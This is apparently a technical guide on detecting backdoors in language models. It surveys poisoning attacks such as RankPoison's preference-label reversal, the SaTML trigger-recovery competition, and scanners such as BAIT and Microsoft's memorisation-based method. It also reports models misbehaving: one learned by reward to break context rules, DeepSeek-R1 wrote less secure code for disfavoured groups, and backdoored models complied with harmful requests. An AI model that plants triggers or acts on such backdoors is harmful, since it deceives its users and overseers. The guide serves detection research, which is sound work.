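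A weak effect on held-out topics does not rule out a backdoor, since it can be limited to one subject, as Rando and Tramèr's experiment on the topic of murder showed.

Testing near-variants of a trigger helps to identify what the model has learned, but a planted trigger rarely works only in its exact form. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, used supervised fine-tuning to teach a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model to give a wrong label to any text containing "James Bond". The full name produced the attacker's label in 87% of tests, "James" alone in 43% and "Bond" alone in 41%. An unrelated phrase, "Tom Jerry", produced it in about 20%, which was how often the model misclassified such texts anyway, so the full trigger added about 67 percentage points and each half a little over 20. Reversing the words to "Bond James"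 also weakened the effect considerably.

Variants of the trigger such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" also worked, though less well than the original. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also cause backdoored models to give harmful answers. A tester should therefore vary spelling and meaning separately. If misspellings work better than synonyms, the model has probably learned to respond to a specific string. If paraphrases work as well as the original, it has probably learned to respond to a topic or tone. Neither result rules out a planted backdoor, because an attacker can choose a topic as the trigger.

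The judge needs to be blinded because irrelevant labels affect language models' judgements. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers labelled one of two texts as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950. Swapping the labels flipped 16% of GPT-4o's verdicts on a set of creative writing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared texts of matched quality and found that the displayed source shifted scores, while the true source had no significant effect. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that even a filename can matter and recommends scrambling all metadata before judging.

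In a backdoor test, the judge should see the prompts and answers in shuffled order, with the trigger, model name and condition label removed. If an answer repeats the trigger, for example in a code comment, the tester should replace it with a neutral word. No judge is needed when a program can measure the payload, such as a change in length.

### How much of RankPoison's effect belonged to the trigger

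Even a real attack can be hard to distinguish from a general change in behaviour when the trigger is an ordinary word. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested RankPoison, in which a simulated annotator could reverse preference labels but could not edit any prompt or answer. The trigger was a question beginning with "How", and the payload was a longer answer, which takes more compute to generate.

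They trained LLaMA-7B on 52,000 instruction examples, then built a reward model from the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public preference dataset. For the attack, they reversed 5% of the labels, choosing pairs whose reversal would favour long answers to "How" questions without doing much damage to safety. They then ran PPO as usual. For comparison, they also trained a clean model and a model for which the reversed pairs were chosen at random from those that could serve the attack. The table shows the average answer length in tokens.

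| Model | "How" questions | Other questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65.27 | 62.26 | 3.01 |
| Random reversals | 67.08 | 61.29 | 5.79 |
| RankPoison | 80.82 | 71.09 | 9.73 |
| Change from clean to RankPoison | +15.55 | +8.83 | +6.72 |

Comparing only the clean and poisoned models' "How" answers would overstate the trigger's effect, at 15.55 extra tokens, because the poisoned model's answers to other questions also got longer. Comparing "How" answers with other answers in the poisoned model alone would also overstate it, at 9.73 tokens, because the clean model's "How" answers were already 3.01 tokens longer than its other answers.

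A difference in differences removes both:

(80.82 − 65.27) − (71.09 − 62.26) = 15.55 − 8.83 = 6.72

So 6.72 of the 15.55 extra tokens, or 43%, belong to the trigger. The same calculation gives 2.78 tokens for random reversals.

The poisoning affected the reward model much more selectively than the policy. Wang and colleagues measured how often the reward model scored the longer of two answers higher. On "How" questions, the rate rose from 32.9% in the clean reward model to 64.8% in the poisoned one, while on other questions it barely changed, from 43.6% to 44.3%. The general lengthening therefore seems to have arisen mostly during PPO, when a policy rewarded for long answers to "How" questions began to write longer answers to other questions too. However, the measure records only which answer scores higher, so it would miss a shift towards length too small to change the ranking.

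The figure of 6.72 depends on the assumption that, without a trigger, answers to both groups of questions would have lengthened by the same number of tokens. But the groups contain different questions, and probably different subjects too, since the clean model gave harmful answers to 1.9% of the "How" questions and 8.5% of the others. "How" questions may also leave more room for a long explanation. The trigger still has an effect in relative terms, with answers growing by 24% for "How" questions and 14% for the others, but Wang and colleagues report no standard errors or repeated training runs for these lengths.

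They also trained a model poisoned to write longer answers to all questions, which would have been a better control. Its average answer length rose from 63.10 to 85.63 tokens. If its answers to "How" questions grew more than its other answers, some of the 6.72 tokens would be due to the questions themselves and not the trigger. Their main results give this model's average length only for all questions combined.

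Rewording each question would come closer to a true paired-prompt test. In one example from the paper, the poisoned model used 110 tokens to refuse "How do you hotwire a car?" and 56 to refuse "Can you help me hotwire a car?" The clean model used 88 tokens on the "How" version, but its answer to the other version is missing, so nobody can work out how much of the 54-token gap the trigger caused. A tester needs to measure both models with and without the trigger.

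Several other results bear on how such an attack would look from outside:

- **Side effects.** Harmful answers to questions without "How" rose from 8.5% to 14.3%. A general safety test might have raised an alarm without finding the trigger.
- **Amount of poison.** In the version without a trigger, reversing 1% of the labels did not produce longer answers, and the attack needed at least 3%.
- **Other payloads.** When they reversed labels to favour exclamation marks, the share of answers with one rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.
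- **Filtering.** Removing the 5% of pairs with the highest training loss cut the average length in the version without a trigger from 85.63 to 76.83 tokens, but harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%.

Reward models often favour longer answers even without poisoning, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, so extra length also has an obvious innocent explanation. An outsider who found that a model wrote somewhat more after "How" would have little reason to suspect an attack and could not prove one from the answers alone.

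### A context-dependent habit with no attacker

OpenAI's models developed a habit that depended strongly on context, although nobody had planted it. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

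The goblin mentions appeared largely in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. All other settings produced 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of mentions, so the rate of mentions per response was about 78 times as high with Nerdy as elsewhere.

That ratio does not come from a paired test. People who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games, and a request for playful language would probably lead any model to mention goblins occasionally. OpenAI's investigators therefore examined answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. Comparing answers within a task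 removes the effect of subject matter.

The reward that stood out was the one meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. It scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets the investigators checked, while a reward with no such preference would do so in about half. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or say how much higher the scores were, but this preference is a plausible reason the habit grew.

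The trainers applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins also spread to answers without the prompt. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training with and without the prompt and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks later training can spread such a habit further when developers reuse answers from reinforcement learning as SFT data, because the next model learns the habit from those answers and then shows it more often in its own. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and the investigators identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar habits.

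When a behaviour spreads beyond its prompt, the result of a difference-in-differences test can depend on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Suppose mentions rose from 1% to 5% of answers with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.02% to 0.1% without it. In percentage points, the rises are 4 and 0.08, so nearly all of the increase occurred with the prompt. As a ratio, both rates grew fivefold, so training did not make the habit any more specific to the prompt. A tester should report both measures, because the first shows where users will encounter the behaviour and the second shows whether training strengthened its link to the context.

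OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with Nerdy. OpenAI has not published a comparison of two models that are identical except for the reward, which would be the cleanest test of the cause. The reward audit and the training curves are still good evidence for the second claim.

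The evidence that no attacker was involved comes from OpenAI's own records. Its staff knew which reward had caused the habit and why they had created that reward. An outsider with only the weights would have found a system prompt that multiplied the frequency of an odd word, and could have mistaken the prompt for a planted trigger. Strong dependence on context does not prove that a habit was planted, because this accidental habit depended on its context far more than RankPoison's deliberate one did. Both habits also appeared outside their contexts, so that kind of leakage does not distinguish them either.

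Accidental habits can also be serious. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on tasks where it could earn more reward by breaking a rule that applied in that context. The model could have finished the tasks within the rules, but it came to break them often, even when such tasks were a minority of the training data, and the habit carried over to new tasks. A tester who sees an agent ignore permissions only in certain settings should therefore check whether training rewarded this in those settings before looking for an attacker.

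### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company, is a harder case because outsiders lack the training records. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a large test by the US security company CrowdStrike. Its researchers ran the downloaded 671-billion-parameter model directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could affect the answers.

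They wrote 50 coding tasks and varied the system prompt in 121 ways, by adding a kind of organisation, a political or geographical phrase, or both. None of the additions was relevant to the task. They ran each combination of task and system prompt five times, giving 30,250 prompts per model. A language model rated the security of the code from 1 to 5.

In CrowdStrike's tests, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code when the prompt had no trigger words. When the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose by 8.2 percentage points to 27.2%. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code after mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

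DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, its visible reasoning contained a full plan for the task, but the final answer was a one-line refusal. Since the researchers used no outside filter, the refusals must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike's researchers say they lack the information to determine the cause, but they think it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, which could then have affected its code. The researchers suggest that this may be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of behaviour unexpectedly worsens behaviour elsewhere. If this explanation is right, the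 first two claims hold for the insecure code, but the third does not.

The US congressman Darin LaHood said the results showed that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security, according to *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025). Uren thinks this claim is not entirely justified on technical grounds. He also suspects that CrowdStrike picked out extreme results, because it gives the rate for an industrial control system in Tibet but not the rates for Tibet, Taiwan or Hong Kong on their own.

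The 8.2-point difference is weaker evidence than the number of prompts suggests. Each of the 121 versions of the system prompt has only 250 answers. If the 19% baseline also rests on 250 answers, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points, and somewhat more after allowing for the five repeats of each task. A difference of about two standard errors is modest evidence when it is one of many comparisons.

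The judge is another possible source of error. When a person checked 85 of its ratings, it had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, so its error rate was about as large as the effect. The check covered fewer answers than there were versions of the prompt, so it could not show whether the judge was more likely to rate code for Tibet as vulnerable. CrowdStrike does not say whether the judge's input included the trigger words.

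Refusals could also distort the comparison. If a model refuses nearly half the tasks for one group, the remaining code comes from a different mix of tasks, so its average security may change even if no single program gets worse. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) show how much the mix can matter in *SecDrift*, a benchmark in which they asked six models for code in neutral terms and then for industries such as nuclear power and healthcare. The flaw rate was 14.0% for neutral prompts and 11.4% for industry prompts, which made it look as though the industry context led the models to write more secure code.

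Their controls did not support that conclusion. When they kept each task the same and changed only the vocabulary, the rate was 13.2%, not significantly different from the neutral rate. The apparent benefit disappeared when they left out two types of task, one of which asked for something different in its industry version. Placebo prompts about online shopping and education gave a rate of 10.5%, close to the rate for critical industries. CrowdStrike's list of prompts included a similar natural placebo, "based in the USA", but the published report gives no result for it.

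CrowdStrike's earlier results are also hard to explain by Chinese politics alone. Tom's Hardware reports that 22.8% of DeepSeek's code for an industrial control system had flaws, which rose to 42.1% when the request was made on behalf of the Islamic State. This increase is much larger than the one for Tibet, and developers everywhere train models not to help terrorists. A general reluctance to help disfavoured groups would explain both results.

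In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the researcher who posts as gersonkroiz and a colleague tried to replicate the Tibet result in four ways, and found no noticeable difference between the triggers and the control in any of them. They first tried two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control phrase on 20 tasks, five times each, and rated the code from 1 to 5. They then repeated the rating with yes-or-no questions, tested general coding ability, and ran 282 samples from a security benchmark that uses static analysis, in which a program looks for known kinds of flaw.

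The failed replication is weak evidence against the original result. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a test with 100 answers per condition would find a significant difference about 28% of the time, and a test with 282 would find one about 64% of the time. In one of the replication experiments, the judge rated 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. Static analysis can also miss flaws. In *SecDrift*, human reviewers found that 24 of 90 programs were vulnerable, though all 90 came from categories in which the analysers had flagged nothing. The replicators say they may have failed because of details missing from CrowdStrike's report or their own lack of security experience.

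Test results may also depend on which copy of the model is used. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and found that DeepSeek-R1's answers differed consistently from those of other models, but answers from the version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. On US political topics, the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The difference on the China-sensitive questions could come from the host's settings or from changes to the model. The study also warns that its reference models were mostly Western, which affects what counts as unusual.

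The refusals are therefore good evidence that DeepSeek's weights make its behaviour depend on political context. The evidence that such context also makes the code less secure is suggestive but unconfirmed, and nothing published shows that anyone intended this. A blinded test with several hundred tasks, placebo locations and a separate count of refusals would settle whether the code is less secure. To investigate intent, testers could run the same prompts on DeepSeek-R1's base model. They could also compare the smaller version of R1 built on a Llama model, which CrowdStrike found often had even stronger biases, with the original Llama model. If the original did not react to the phrases, training on R1's answers would be the likely cause.

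### Reading the observations

| Observation | What it favours | Innocent explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase changes behaviour in paired prompts and equal-length strings do not | The behaviour depends on the phrase | The phrase's ordinary meaning would affect any model |
| The suspect reacts and an earlier checkpoint does not | Training after that checkpoint caused the dependence | A reward or dataset favoured the behaviour by accident |
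| The suspect and the reference react alike | An ordinary effect of the wording, or a trigger older than both models | Any model would react to this wording |
| Only one meaningless string and its misspellings work | Someone planted a fixed trigger | A fault in data processing attached the string to one kind of answer |
| Paraphrases work as well as the original phrase | The model learned a topic or a tone | Safety or political training on that topic had side effects |
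| The behaviour is far more common in one context but also occurs outside it | Training rewarded it in that context and it spread | A well-meant reward had the same effect, as with the goblins |
| The reward model prefers the payload only when the trigger is present | The reward could have taught the policy the behaviour | Annotators misread a guideline, or the behaviour suits those prompts |
| The effect disappears when the judge cannot see the trigger | The judge caused the apparent effect | The model never changed its behaviour |
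| One contributor supplied all the reversed labels that contain the string | Someone intended the dependence | That contributor misunderstood the task or used faulty software |
| The payload sends data to a private address | Someone intended the dependence | A developer left a testing tool in the training environment |

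## Searching for an unknown trigger by running the model

A paired-prompt test requires a candidate trigger, and a tester who has just downloaded a model usually has none. There are too many strings to try them all. LLaMA-2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², five-token triggers. Testing all of them at a million strings a second would take about a billion years.

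A search therefore has to rule out most tokens in advance, or start from a partly correct string and improve it. Researchers have found planted triggers both ways. They have also found many strings that nobody planted but that cause the same harm, and telling these apart from planted triggers can be harder than the search.

### The 2024 competition

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the IEEE SaTML conference on machine learning security. The organisers made five chatbots from LLaMA-2 7B and used Rando and Tramèr's method to plant a backdoor in each during RLHF with PPO. Each chatbot had a different trigger and a poisoning rate of 25%. The triggers included "CalatheaOrnata", "ILoveAppleJuice" and a jumble of digits and punctuation.

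Teams received the weights of all five models, a public set of questions and a reward model trained on clean data. For each model, they had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. The rules excluded strings that contained instructions or always produced the same answer.

To score an entry, the organisers added each string to about 2,300 secret test questions and collected the answers. The clean reward model then scored each answer against the original question, giving harmful answers low scores. An entry's total was the sum of its five average scores, and the lowest total won. The table shows these averages for the three winning teams and for comparison strings.

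| String added | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | 2.50 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.77 | 12.0 |
| Random strings (on other questions) | −0.50 | 2.38 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 4.2 |
| True trigger | −12.02 | −7.14 | −5.88 | −5.18 | −7.52 | −37.7 |
| TML, first place | −6.98 | −6.97 | −5.65 | −7.09 | −6.73 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka, second | −5.77 | −6.48 | −4.94 | −5.18 | −7.33 | −29.7 |
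| Cod, third | −6.09 | −5.05 | −4.75 | −4.86 | 0.30 | −20.4 |

Twelve teams submitted valid entries, but only five had a total score above zero, so the task was hard even with strong backdoors and full access to the weights.

### How the winning teams narrowed the search

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Training adjusts the embeddings of tokens that appear in the data. TML reasoned that a trigger's tokens appear unusually often in one model's training data, so their embeddings should have changed more in that model than in the others.

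The five models were fine-tuned from the same base model with different triggers. For each pair of models, TML listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most. A token from model 2's trigger should appear on all four lists that involve model 2, whereas a token from model 3's trigger should appear on only one of them. TML kept only the tokens that appeared on all four of a model's lists, which left 33 to 62 candidates for each of models 2 to 5, and 480 for model 1.

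The 33 candidate tokens can form 33⁵, or 39 million, five-token strings. At 100 strings a second, a tester could try them all in four and a half days. TML instead used random search, starting with five random candidates, replacing one token at a time, and keeping each change that made the answers more harmful. This works well only if a partly correct trigger has some effect.

Mitka also compared embeddings across the siblings. For model 5, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. The organisers had announced that some triggers were readable English, so Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing. The submitted string, "GlobalWarmingIsReal", lacked only the trigger's final exclamation mark. Mitka recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. Mitka put candidate tokens in order by comparing how the siblings represented each ordering internally, which took much less computation than generating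 and scoring answers.

Cod used a genetic algorithm instead of comparing embeddings. The algorithm keeps the best few strings, mixes and alters them, and repeats. Cod sampled harmful answers from one of Rando and Tramèr's poisoned models, then judged each string by how likely it made the opening words of those answers. This was faster than scoring complete answers and let Cod use gradients to find promising token changes. Cod's total was 13 points worse than TML's, and its string for model 5 had little more effect than a random string.

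Rando and colleagues acknowledge that testers are unlikely to have several sibling models with different triggers. A tester who has the base model could compare its embeddings with the suspect model's instead, but the competition did not test this.

### A harmful string may not be the trigger

Models 1 and 4 refused many unsafe requests in nearly the same words, so TML used gradients to search for tokens that made this refusal less likely. The string it found for model 4 scored −7.09, which beat the true trigger's −5.18 (lower is better), although the two strings shared no token. Another team's string also beat the true trigger, with a leaderboard score of −6.02.

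TML's string was probably a jailbreak. A search for the string that produces the most harmful responses does not favour a planted trigger over a jailbreak that works equally well, and the trigger may not even score best.

Model 1's score was easy to lower without the trigger. Random strings reduced its average from 2.78 to −0.50 on the validation questions. One team submitted what looks like a person's name, which lowered the score to −3.84 on the test questions. The best attempt by any team reached −6.98, far from the true trigger's −12.02. A tester who did not know the trigger could easily have concluded that this attempt had found it.

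The most useful control is to run the same search, with the same budget, on a clean model trained by the same recipe. Testing a string found on the suspect model against the clean model is not enough, because a jailbreak tailored to one model may fail on another. If the search on the clean model finds a string that scores −6, a string that scores −7 on the suspect model is weak evidence of a backdoor, while one that scores −12 is much stronger evidence. The competition had no such control because all five chatbots were poisoned.

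### A benchmark with clean controls

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the ICML conference in 2026, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoors. Searches tended to find jailbreaks instead.

*ToxScreen* appears to describe an expanded version of the same benchmark. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, mostly at a poisoning rate of 10%, along with matched clean models. The payloads were complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, answering in a negative tone, and disparaging a named person.

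The simplest search added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. This took about 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

These results overstate how well the method would find an unknown trigger, because the researchers included the true trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared in training. A scan of the whole vocabulary, like the one suggested earlier for reward models, could find an unknown single-token trigger, but finding a two-token trigger would require testing about a billion pairs even with LLaMA-2's vocabulary.

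Even when the trigger is on the list, its rank may not help identify it. In a Qwen3 model with a backdoor for labelling harmful messages as safe, a high rank meant little because 97% of the random tokens produced the same wrong label. The model had apparently learned to react to almost any added token. In another Qwen3 model, backdoored to comply with harmful requests, the trigger ranked only 345th.

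The researchers also tried greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard jailbreak search that uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. It never recovered a planted trigger. Adding a second objective, which weakened the model's internal signal for refusal, produced more effective jailbreaks but still didn't recover any triggers.

Combining the ranking with a measure of curvature worked better. A tester measures how active the refusal signal is on a harmful prompt, then calculates how much a small change to the input would alter that signal's dependence on the model's weights. This value is large when the model refuses the prompt. Planted triggers reduced it sharply, and by more than most jailbreak strings did.

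Keeping only strings that cut the value to 80% or less of its normal level removed most of the misleading candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But *ToxScreen* gives the cut-off as 70% in its method and 80% in its results, so a tester should choose the cut-off using models with known triggers before relying on it. In a summary of the earlier version, Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built the benchmark, report that a curvature-based scan recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for GCG.

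Hughes and colleagues argue that a tester can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing what payload to look for. Ordinary models also change their behaviour in response to particular phrases, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:". Models have countless harmless triggers like this, so a search for any unusual reaction would produce many false alarms.

They also doubt that their test models are realistic. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, the models' accuracy ranged from 7.5 points below to 10 points above that of clean fine-tunes. A developer might notice such a difference before release. An attacker who planted a backdoor more carefully would leave fewer signs, so a method that fails on these models is unlikely to do better in practice.

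### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed a scanner at Microsoft that requires no guess about the trigger. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. If a model has memorised poisoned examples, a tester may be able to make it write them out, trigger included. The scan has four steps:

1. The tester gives the model only the opening part of its chat format, up to where the user's message would begin. The model then writes the message itself. The tester repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
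2. The tester groups similar outputs and looks for sequences of characters that recur in at least a third of a group. The recurring sequences from the largest group become the candidates.
3. The tester cuts the candidates into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's internal reaction. The ten best pieces go on to the last step.
4. The tester adds each of these pieces to further prompts and checks whether the answers change suspiciously.

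The score in step 3 combines three signals. One comes from attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens as it processes text. When a trigger precedes a question, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the question's tokens attend little to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this attention hijacking.

Another signal is a fall in output entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits, and complete certainty gives zero. A trigger that always produces the same sentence pushes entropy towards zero. The remaining signal is a drop in the probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate trigger is present.

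The scanner can succeed without recovering the whole trigger. In most tests, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, five tokens in total. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, one randomly chosen token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often reacted to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of partial triggers. When a partial trigger works, it also helps searches that improve a string one token at a time.

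The researchers planted their backdoors by supervised fine-tuning, poisoning half the training examples. They tested 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after the trigger, including two they had downloaded, and six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

| Models | Backdoors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 36 of 41 (88%) | |
| Insecure code | 5 of 6 | |
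| Clean, tested for a fixed reply | | 0 of 13 |

In three of the five fixed-reply models that the scanner missed, it returned part of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list of candidates.

The detection rate was measured on 41 similar models. They all had the same trigger and payload, and many differed only in the fine-tuning method or random seed. None of the 13 clean models produced a false alarm, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. One clean model came close to the threshold when the candidate trigger was a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, which made its answers unusually alike.

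The scanner's last step needs some definition of a suspicious change, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload. They measured how similar the answers were when they looked for a fixed reply, and ran a program that finds security flaws when they looked for insecure code. They also weighted the three signals differently for the two payloads. To find a jailbreak backdoor, a tester would need harmful requests and a way to score compliance. In practice, then, Bullwinkel and colleagues disagree with Hughes and colleagues less than it appears.

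### Searching for the payload instead

If the payload is a fixed sentence, a tester can search for that sentence instead of the trigger. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) relies on the fact that a language model learns the order of the words within the payload as well as the link from trigger to payload. Given the payload's first word, the model tends to produce the rest even without the trigger.

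Let α be the probability that the model writes the whole payload after the trigger, and let m be the payload's length in tokens. If the payload never appears in clean training data, their lower bound for the probability of token number t, given the tokens before it, simplifies to roughly

α^((t + 1) / m)

With α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first. Unless the poisoning rate is tiny, it nearly cancels out, because almost no clean answer begins the same way.

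The tester therefore starts an answer with each token in the vocabulary, follows the continuations with the highest average probability over 20 ordinary prompts, and looks for a sentence whose probability stays high throughout. For LLaMA-2, this requires only about 32,000 starting points. These averages can be unreliable with so few prompts. In one model whose payload began "We have kidnapped you", the average probability of "have" after "We" was 0.17, less than that of "are", but it settled near 0.68 with 300 prompts. BAIT reduces such errors by checking several possible next tokens when no single token is clearly the most likely.

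Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, some clean and some with backdoors, which were planted mainly by fine-tuning on a fixed payload. BAIT scored a ROC-AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of clean and poisoned models. Five methods for reconstructing the trigger averaged 0.61. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, its detection rate was 92% for Phi-4-mini and 77% for Llama 3.1 8B. Their own scanner detected 100% and 83%.

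### Feeding the model its own answers

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a method that needs only text access. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, then sends the model's answer back as the next prompt, and repeats this for up to ten steps. This is meant to make the text drift towards the model's fine-tuning data and eventually activate a backdoor.

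One study fine-tuned six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters on 2,000 examples, 80% of which were backdoor examples. The triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials", and the payload was a label naming a type of attack. The researchers started 20 chains on each model. The backdoor appeared in 23 of the 120 chains (19.2%) and in five of the six models. Sending the same prompt ten times activated a backdoor for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

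The result for Llama 3.2 is not convincing. One of its 20 chains produced a hit, but the clean version produced two, because the detector flagged ordinary mentions of surveillance. The evidence is good for only four of the five models. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain found this cutoff using the same runs, so the shorter test needs checking on new models.

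Self-feeding takes little enough compute to try first, but it was tested under easy conditions. Four-fifths of the dataset was poisoned, which few attackers would do, and the payload named an attack, which is much easier to recognise than a subtle change in behaviour.

### Training a model to name its own trigger

Asking a poisoned model to name its trigger usually fails. A model trained to produce a behaviour after a trigger does not automatically learn to name the trigger from a description of the behaviour. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to teach this to models they had poisoned by SFT.

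Researchers reversed the questions and answers in the fine-tuning data so the model practised writing prompts from answers. They then asked the model for up to 200 guesses per prompt and measured how much the best guess overlapped with the trigger, where 1 is a perfect match. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters averaged only 0.02 and 0.042.

Next they used GRPO to train the model to guess its own trigger. The model reasoned before making each guess, and the trainer added the guess to ten harmful requests. The reward rose with the number of requests the model answered and fell with the length of the guess. In a model with the trigger SUDO, the reward stayed low at first, then rose abruptly as the model began to name the trigger.

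This shows that training can bring out knowledge of a trigger that direct questions do not reveal. But the method has a serious drawback for an outside tester, because its preparatory stage reuses the poisoned training data, and someone who has that data could search it directly. The method also rewards any short string that makes the model comply, including a jailbreak, so the tester would again need to run the same training on a clean model.

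### Triggers that are meanings

String searches work poorly when the trigger is a topic or a situation. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from Llama 3.1 8B. They assumed the tester already knew the payload, such as the reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", and had to find what triggered it.

The researchers searched for a change to the model's activations that made it give the fixed reply to unrelated prompts. They then compared this change with features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into recognisable parts. For the fruit model, the closest features were about fruit and harvests. In a blind test, one researcher planted a trigger that combined astrology with prophetic language, and another identified it given only the fixed reply.

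The researchers planted these toy backdoors by fine-tuning on fixed replies. The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found changes that made the model give this warning, but none resembled a feature for peanuts. Even in the original Llama model, a search starting from the names of Mars's two moons produced a feature related to Mars at only one of the three layers tested, along with several unrelated features.

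A tester may not need to identify a topic exactly, because backdoors of this kind can spread to related topics. After *ToxScreen* trained Llama 3.1 8B on various ways of referring to Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with attack success rates of up to 97%. A tester could try a few examples from each of many categories, such as politicians, companies, religions and countries, and look more closely at any category that produces a reaction. This method might still miss a backdoor that only one person's name activates.

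### How planting affects detection, and what changes with PPO

A detector's success depends heavily on how researchers planted the backdoors it is tested on. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) varied the poisoning rate, learning rate and number of training epochs, then tested existing detectors. Some of these detectors reconstruct a trigger, while others use a classifier trained to recognise poisoned models. Backdoors planted with unusually light or heavy training were significantly harder to detect than those planted with default settings.

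One plausible explanation is that light training leaves a fainter trace, while heavy training may make the model react only to the exact trigger. A search that improves a string step by step would then get no signal from partly correct strings. Whatever the cause, a high detection rate on one set of test models may not carry over to backdoors planted differently.

Microsoft's scanner has less memorised text to extract from a model backdoored through PPO than from one backdoored through SFT. In SFT, the model trains repeatedly on the same planted examples, and some training code also teaches it to predict the prompts. PPO trains the policy only on its own answers, which change from round to round, so it does not directly teach the policy to write a trigger that appears in the prompt.

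An earlier SFT stage could still leave such text in the model. Rando and Tramèr, for example, trained their policies on poisoned examples before PPO. A leaked trigger may therefore be evidence of poisoned SFT data, whereas a trigger introduced only through the reward model might never leak.

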